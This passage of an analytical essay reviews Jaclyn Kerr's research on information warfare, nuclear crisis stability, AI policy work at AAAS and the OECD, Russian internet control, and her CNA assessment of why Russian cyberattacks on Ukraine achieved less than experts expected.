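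A version of the report became a chapter in *Artificial Intelligence, China, Russia, and the Global Order*, which Nicholas Wright edited for Air University Press in October 2019. Kerr had joined a panel on the same subject that March. The book's title gives AI more prominence than her laboratory report does.

### Information warfare with Herbert Lin

Kerr's best-known collaboration at this time was with Herbert Lin, a scholar of cyber policy at CISAC. *On Cyber-Enabled Information Warfare and Information Operations* first circulated in August 2017 (Lin and Kerr, 2017). They revised it in 2019, and the final version appeared in an Oxford handbook of cybersecurity (Lin and Kerr, 2021).

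They defined information warfare and influence operations as the deliberate use of information to confuse or mislead an adversary and perhaps influence its choices. These operations are hostile but are not war under international law. They also differ from most cyberattacks, which exploit flaws in computer systems, because an influence campaign can use a social network as its designers intended.

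CISAC's *Greatest cyber threat to democracies in 'brain space'* quotes the draft's unusual account of victory, in which one side wins when the other side's political goals come to match its own and the losing side is "openly willing". The winner doesn't have to destroy an army or force a surrender. Even an attacker with no particular goal can benefit from confusion, because a divided government is less likely to act quickly.

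Lin and Kerr argued that information warfare exploits weaknesses in human psychology. People tend to accept information that confirms what they already believe, and repetition can make a false claim seem true. In slides for the National Academies, *On Cyber-Enabled IWIO (Information Warfare and Influence Operations)* (2017), Lin explained how the internet makes these old weaknesses easier to exploit. Messages travel quickly and cheaply across borders, and their authors can remain anonymous and use personal data to tailor messages to small groups. Democracies are more exposed because they protect free speech, while authoritarian governments can restrict what their citizens see.

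The slides describe influence operations as decisive mainly where small margins matter, as in a close election, and any effect on the result as hard to prove. Lin did not claim that such operations were as powerful as nuclear weapons, and he thought increased polarization was the more important consequence of Russian interference.

In *Developing Responses to Cyber-Enabled Information Warfare and Influence Operations*, Lin (2018) acknowledged that the scarcity of proposed remedies was the weakest part of the paper with Kerr. Lin proposed research on several possible remedies, including warning people about false claims before they encounter them, identifying automated accounts, and making political advertising more transparent.

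*Influence War and Ethics*, a 2024 article from Georgetown, disputes treating foreign influence campaigns as warfare. It also rejects accounts based on sovereignty and self-determination. Lin and Kerr partly avoid the first objection by denying that these campaigns are war in the legal sense, but military language still shapes their argument. Lin's account has "weapons", a "battlespace" and no noncombatants, which makes ordinary political persuasion look more like an attack than it may be.

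A successful operation is also hard to recognize. If the target population willingly adopts the attacker's goals, the result may look like an ordinary change of opinion. Lin suggested looking for foreign involvement, automated accounts, and attacks on the legitimacy of institutions such as universities and the professional press. But citizens criticize those institutions for their own reasons, and Lin accepted that any judgment about an attack would have a strong political dimension.

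This brings the argument uncomfortably close to the Russian idea of information security, which Kerr had shown governments using against domestic critics. Lin and Kerr were concerned more narrowly with deliberate foreign manipulation, but a democratic government that treated harmful content as a military threat could end up using similar powers against its own citizens. Participants at Kerr's 2018 workshop discussed part of this problem, the difficulty of confronting propaganda without weakening the case for free expression.

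The empirical evidence was limited too. Maness, Jensen and colleagues (2020) argued in *Cyber conflict at the intersection of information operations* that scholars had generally failed to examine actual cyber-enabled information operations empirically. Psychological biases can explain why such a campaign might work, but they don't show how many people changed their minds because of it.

### Information and nuclear crises

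Kerr's work with Kristin Ven Bruusgaard, a specialist in Russian nuclear strategy, was closer to Livermore's central mission. They presented a paper at Stanford in September 2018 and published it in 2020 in *Three Tweets to Midnight*, a Hoover Institution book.

*Crisis Stability and the Impact of the Information Ecosystem* (Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr, 2020) begins with the traditional definition of crisis stability, in which no side has an incentive to use nuclear weapons first. That incentive depends on how much better off a country would be if it struck first than if it waited and struck second. Vulnerable missiles increase the danger because their owner may feel pressure to use them before losing them. Crisis stability also conflicts with deterrence, because if everyone knew that no crisis could become nuclear, nuclear weapons would do nothing to discourage smaller acts of aggression.

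The authors compared a modern crisis with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. President Kennedy's administration had six days to deliberate before he addressed the public, and it persuaded two major newspapers to delay their reports. Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, both favored aggressive responses at first but later preferred more cautious ones. Today the public might learn of a crisis as soon as its leaders did, or earlier. Leaders would then have less time to reconsider, and rumors and public criticism could make it harder for them to back down.

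More information would not necessarily help. Officials sorting quickly through a lot of unreliable material may fall back on what they already believe. An adversary could also plant false reports, mislead intelligence analysts or send messages directly to soldiers' phones, as happened during the conflict in Ukraine. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr gave the example of an unverified report of a nuclear explosion in disputed territory. If the governments involved had spent years lying to each other, a private denial might not be enough to calm the crisis.

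The chapter's mechanisms are plausible, but some of its evidence points the other way. Satellite images now make it harder to deploy missiles secretly, as the Soviet Union did in Cuba, and leaders can contact each other much faster. One of the most dangerous moments in 1962 came from too little communication. Soviet submariners thought American signals to surface might be an attack, and one officer's opposition kept them from using a nuclear weapon. The chapter doesn't establish whether the new dangers are greater than the old ones.

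Recent crises offer a better test than a comparison with 1962. Freedman and Williams took this approach in a later book on state information campaigns, asking whether social media had so far been a "game changer" in strategic affairs. One of their cases was the 2019 Kashmir crisis between India and Pakistan, both nuclear powers, which ended without the use of nuclear weapons. A single case can't show that social media is harmless, but a study of what leaders read, believed and decided could show whether the pressures Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr described affected them. Ven Bruusgaard and Kerr had called for research on how the information environment influences decisions about war and peace, including in different political systems.

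## The State Department and National Defense University since 2019

Kerr left Livermore in 2019. That year she advised the staff of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission and then began a fellowship at the State Department. Brookings lists the advisory role but doesn't describe the work, so it isn't clear whether she influenced any of the commission's recommendations.

The State Department fellowship came from the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), which places scientists and engineers in government offices. Kerr worked for the Secretary of State's science and technology adviser. She advised on digital technology policy, especially where it affected human rights, democracy and national security. After the COVID-19 pandemic began partway through the year, she also helped with efforts to apply new technology to the problems it caused in local communities.

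### Trustworthy AI

Kerr did her most direct work on artificial intelligence during her fellowship year. In September 2020 she and three other AAAS fellows published *Toward Trustworthy and Responsible Artificial Intelligence Policy Development* (Madhavan, Kerr and colleagues, 2020), a six-page article in *IEEE Intelligent Systems*. It presents the fellows' views and surveys some of the US government's work on AI.

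Madhavan and colleagues write that people tend to imagine AI either as a hostile superintelligence or as a cure for most human problems, and that both pictures distract from narrower questions about justice, democracy and authoritarianism, and military competition. Opaque systems and limited public understanding make the problem worse. Governments usually make policy after something has gone wrong. The fellows thought governments could do better by acting early, either to give new technology a safe environment in which to develop or to prevent foreseeable harm. This requires officials who understand the technology, so governments need to bring technical experts into policymaking.

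Few readers would disagree with this, but it is hard to know when to act. A rule written before a technology is in use may address the wrong danger. The conclusion also favors programs like the one that employed all four authors, although that doesn't make it wrong.

Kerr's other AI work that year was with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body made up mostly of wealthy democracies. The OECD had adopted AI principles in 2019, and it formed an expert group to find practical ways to apply them. According to the OECD plan for the group, agreed in June 2020, the principles covered inclusive growth, human rights and fairness, transparency, security and safety, and accountability.

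The group surveyed organizations about what they were already doing and received 75 submissions, about half of them from companies. Each expert reviewed six to eight, and none could review a submission from their own organization. According to the OECD's *Tools for Trustworthy AI*, the main difficulty was that the submissions were too different to compare. Some were tools that others could reuse, such as software for detecting bias. Others described a use of AI, such as fraud detection, and a few were documents about a particular issue. The group separated the three kinds and built a framework for comparing the tools, which the OECD published in June 2021.

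A company could use the framework to find a tool suited to its purpose, but would need other evidence to judge whether the tool would make an AI system safer or fairer. The group planned to later add case studies of tools in use.

Kerr's own contribution is hard to judge. She appears on a March 2021 list of more than 90 "members and observers", which doesn't distinguish between the two. It lists her in the US delegation with her State Department title, although she had moved to NDU the year before.

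### The university posts

Kerr's research post at INSS focused on the future of defense and technology. The post moved to a different center within the institute in 2024, and she received the professorship in 2025.

Her outside posts deal with similar subjects. At Brookings she belongs to a center for security, strategy and technology and to an initiative on AI and emerging technology. She also served on a transatlantic working group on disinformation. She teaches at Georgetown's CERES.

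A CISAC page lists the role of AI in national security and foreign policy among the subjects Kerr has researched and taught, but the listing doesn't include her views on it. The three publications on the page, from 2022 and 2023, have titles about the Russian internet, disinformation and the dictator's dilemma.

### The Russian internet after the invasion

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 changed the system Kerr had been studying since her doctorate. Her article "Runet's Critical Juncture" appeared in the *SAIS Review of International Affairs* that September. RuNet is the Russian-language internet and the part of the internet under Russian jurisdiction. Political scientists use "critical juncture" for a period when decisions can set a country on a course that is hard to leave.

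Kerr later cited the article in *Assessing Russian Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine* (2023), a paper for CNA, a research organization that works for the US Navy. She called Russia's wartime crackdown on independent media and free expression unprecedented. The authorities had imprisoned many journalists, activists and protesters, and many others had left the country to continue their work abroad. The government also encouraged people to show active support for the war.

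In 2018 Kerr described a Russian model that blocked selectively and relied more on vague laws, pressure on companies and pro-government content. The part about selective blocking became out of date in 2022, when Russia cut off Facebook, Instagram and Twitter. The part about content held up better, because the government added heavier censorship to its older methods without giving them up. A Google report that Kerr cites found that most of the covert information operations the company had disrupted on its own services were meant to maintain support for the war inside Russia. These operations increased before the invasion, during it, and again when the government mobilized troops in September 2022.

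Even so, its control was incomplete. Pro-war bloggers criticized how the army was fighting, and Kerr saw the June 2023 mutiny led by Evgeny Prigozhin, head of the Wagner mercenary group, as a sign of how much this mattered.

The change also seems likely to last. In *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power*, a report for the Atlantic Council think tank in Washington, Sherman (2025) describes isolation from foreign technology as a long-standing aim that the Kremlin is increasingly achieving. Russia has become more self-sufficient in software but more dependent on Chinese hardware. Sherman also links internet control at home to cyber operations abroad, since the Kremlin believes that Western companies and civil society groups use the internet to undermine it. Kerr had come to a similar view of this link during her fellowships at Stanford and Harvard.

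### The dilemma revisited

In May 2023, Kerr returned to the digital dictator's dilemma in *Political and Economic Tradeoffs*, a short essay for an e-book on digital repression from the journal *Global Policy*. She had used the dilemma in her doctoral work to explain why similar governments had different internet policies, and now used it to explain why so many of them had adopted stricter ones over the previous decade.

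Kerr argues that both sides of the dilemma changed. In the 2000s many undemocratic governments saw the internet mainly as a source of growth, and hybrid regimes in particular avoided obvious censorship. The protests of the early 2010s made an open internet look more dangerous. She contrasts Dmitry Medvedev, who toured Silicon Valley as Russia's president in 2010, with Vladimir Putin, who called the internet a "CIA project" four years later.

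Restricting the internet also became easier because governments could learn from one another and buy affordable censorship and surveillance systems on the world market. As democracies disagreed more about what internet freedom required, ignoring their advice did less damage to a government's reputation. Rivalry between the major powers then gave governments another reason to keep data and technology under national control.

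Kerr thought governments were closing the gap between their online and offline policies as a result. Updating her doctoral statistics could test this. If the essay is right, countries that filtered less than her regression line predicted, such as Russia and Kazakhstan, should have moved toward the line since then. Kerr didn't run that comparison, and the essay contains no new data.

The essay's argument may also help explain Russia's censorship in 2022. Ukraine was urging technology companies to leave Russia, and many skilled Russian workers emigrated soon after the invasion. A government that is already losing foreign companies and programmers has less to protect by keeping the internet open. But the war also made criticism more dangerous to the government, so it is hard to tell how much these departures influenced its decision to censor.

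Kerr repeated her earlier criticism of the model but still found it useful for countries whose internal politics are hard to observe. AI appears in the essay only in a list of technologies that raise new concerns about ethics and the spread of weapons.

### What experts expected in Ukraine

The CNA paper is Kerr's most detailed study from these years. She wanted to know why experts who followed the same war disagreed so much about its cyber side. Some called it the first full-scale cyberwar, while others wrote about the "dog that didn't bark."

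Before the invasion, many Western experts expected Russia to launch spectacular cyberattacks. Russia had a long record of cyber operations, including attacks that briefly cut power in parts of Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. In 2017, its NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to about 65 countries. Many experts also assumed that governments had held back their most destructive attacks in peacetime and would use them in a full-scale war. According to *The New York Times*, most early tabletop exercises about an invasion began with overwhelming cyberattacks that took down Ukraine's internet and perhaps its power grid. Other predictions included disabled weapons, explosions or floods caused by hacked equipment, and attacks on Western banks in retaliation for sanctions.

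Sherman points out that Lennart Maschmeyer and Nadiya Kostyuk, two scholars of cyber conflict, disagreed and predicted two weeks before the invasion that cyber operations would be secondary.

### What happened

Russia did launch cyberattacks against Ukraine. The day before the invasion, hackers from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, used data-destroying malware called Foxblade against 19 Ukrainian government bodies and infrastructure operators. The next day, as troops crossed the border, an attack on the satellite company Viasat disabled modems in Ukraine and across Europe and affected more than 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. On March 1, a cyberattack brought down a major Ukrainian broadcaster and missiles hit Kyiv's television tower.

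Kerr collected counts of cyberattacks on Ukraine. Microsoft recorded 237 operations against the country by late April 2022, and Ukraine's computer emergency team reported more than 1,123 attacks in the first six months, three times the earlier rate. By early 2023 Russia had used nine new families of data-destroying malware.

But cyberattacks never caused a nationwide blackout or brought down the whole banking system. To shut off internet service in a place Russia occupied, its soldiers took over the provider's buildings, and Russia used explosives to damage the power grid. The paper compares conventional bombing with Industroyer2, malware that could have cut power to two million people. Ukrainian responders found the malware in the power grid in April 2022 and disabled it before its timer went off. Bombing later shut down more than 40% of the grid.

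Kerr's main argument is that the two groups of experts were answering different questions. Microsoft, Google and government agencies, which were helping to defend Ukraine, reported how active Russia was. Outside analysts asked how much that activity affected the war. Russia could have been extremely active and still achieved little, so both groups could be right.

Defenders also saw attacks as they happened, while outsiders depended on public reports that came late and left things out. Some of the earliest articles about a missing cyberwar were probably just uninformed. Kerr didn't think this explained the later ones, because many were by specialists who knew how much they couldn't see.

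This is convincing, and it should make readers careful with the counts. The total of 237 operations includes spying and disinformation as well as destructive attacks, and one successful operation may matter more than many failed ones. Companies that helped stop the attacks also had some reason to stress the size of the threat. However, strategic effect is no easier to measure. David Cattler and Daniel Black, two NATO officials whom Kerr cites, argued that no single kind of military operation decides a war, so it was unfair to expect cyberattacks to do so. Kerr didn't propose a measure that both groups could use.

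### Why the attacks achieved less than expected

Kerr sorted the explanations other experts had given. Most of them fit into six groups.

| Explanation | Main argument |
|---|---|
| Poor preparation | Russia planned secretly for a short war, and complex cyber operations need more time and intelligence |
| Overestimated ability | Russia had shown that it could cut power, but never on a large scale |
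| Divided organization | Russia's intelligence agencies compete with one another, and no unified cyber command directs them |
| Ukrainian defense | Ukraine had been improving its defenses since 2014, with help from companies and foreign governments |
| Restraint | Russia wanted to use Ukraine's networks itself, avoid escalation, or save its best tools |
| Limits of cyberattacks | Their timing and results are uncertain, so a missile is often quicker and more reliable |

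Kerr thought some combination of these might be true, and she did not rank them. If Russia was holding back, it could do much more damage later, but if cyberattacks are poorly suited to open war, it probably couldn't.

Some of her evidence helps to separate them. Russia's attempt to cut Ukraine's power with the Industroyer2 malware counts against restraint, at least toward the power supply, and its failure is good evidence that Ukrainian defense was important. But Russian hackers altered some of their older malware so that it would stay inside Ukrainian networks, presumably to avoid drawing in other countries. Russia may therefore have been much more cautious about where its attacks spread than about the damage they did in Ukraine. Even that caution had limits, since Russia used ransomware called Prestige in Poland, a NATO member, in October 2022.

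There is also good evidence that Ukraine had outside help. In December 2021 US Cyber Command sent a team to search Ukrainian networks for intruders, and it stayed until days before the invasion. Western companies helped move government data from vulnerable servers to the cloud. Ukraine's success suggested that defenders might do better than expected, though many experts had long believed that cyberspace favors the attacker. Kerr considered the defenders' success good news for stability, because a government that trusts its defenses has less reason to strike first, but she thought it was too early to be sure. Her only remark on AI in this discussion is that observers credited new AI-based tools with helping defenders detect attacks earlier.

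Kerr also noticed that most analysts had looked only at Russia's operations. This left out groups like the Cyber Partisans, Belarusian hackers who disrupted railways early in the war to slow Russian troop movements. Poor logistics contributed to Russia's failure to take Kyiv quickly, though nobody has established how much the hackers added to the problem.

### Information warfare and misread threats

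Experts had also expected Russia to do well in information warfare, but in Ukraine it mostly didn't. President Volodymyr Zelensky posted a video from Kyiv on the second day of the invasion to show the government was still there, and Ukrainian officials answered false stories quickly. Kerr pointed out that influence campaigns work best when people are inattentive and, as Lin had also argued, when small margins matter. Ukrainians in 2022 were paying close attention, and most strongly supported defending their country.

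From this, Kerr argued more broadly that Western experts had wrongly assumed a government skilled at covert operations in peacetime would be equally skilled in open war. Some, she said, had also expected Russia to carry out the attacks they themselves most feared. But she warned against underestimating Russia, because its poor performance in Ukraine didn't mean it would fail at slower campaigns in the countries Ukraine depended on for weapons and money.

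Her evidence includes stories from the state broadcaster RT that stressed disagreements between Poland and Germany, and a November 2022 leak of messages said to come from Moldovan politicians. These examples show that Russia was trying to divide Ukraine's supporters, but not that it succeeded. Kerr found the same gap between activity and effect in reports on cyberattacks.

She connected these misreadings to the idea that rivals may understand cyberspace so differently that they misjudge each other, which comes from her January 2023 chapter "Concept Misalignment and Cyberspace Instability". The West, for example, focuses on networks and computers, while Russia has a broader idea of information security. Kerr suggested in the CNA paper that such differences could make a crisis more dangerous even if defenses improved. This extends her work at Livermore on crisis stability, but the paper doesn't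 identify a case from the Ukraine war in which such a misunderstanding led to escalation.

### A later assessment

Sherman returned to the question in May 2025, a year and a half after Kerr's paper, and credited Kerr with compiling and sorting several of the leading explanations. Sherman argued more firmly than Kerr that many causes operated together, and criticized attempts to attribute the outcome to Ukrainian defense alone.

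Sherman's most useful addition is to distinguish what Russian hackers can do from how well Russia used them in the war. The agencies are capable, but they often work separately. In 2016 the GRU and Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, both broke into the Democratic National Committee, and they may not have known about each other. Sherman suggests that early in the Ukraine war, the SVR may similarly have been trying to collect information from computers that hackers linked to other agencies were trying to wipe. This is plausible, but Sherman doesn't give a confirmed example from the war.

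The report also gives more attention to people outside the government. Criminals, contractors and patriotic hackers sometimes work for the state and sometimes for themselves, and a security service may protect a group and later arrest its members. Analysts who count only the operations of state agencies will miss part of the threat, but they will overestimate how well organized it is if they assume that the Kremlin ordered every attack.

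Kerr and Sherman agree that Russia remained dangerous despite its disappointing results in Ukraine. Neither ranked the explanations for those results, although Sherman had three years of war to consider, twice as much as Kerr. To rank them, researchers would need to know which attacks Russia planned and abandoned, which defenders stopped, and which Russia never tried. Much of that information is probably still secret.
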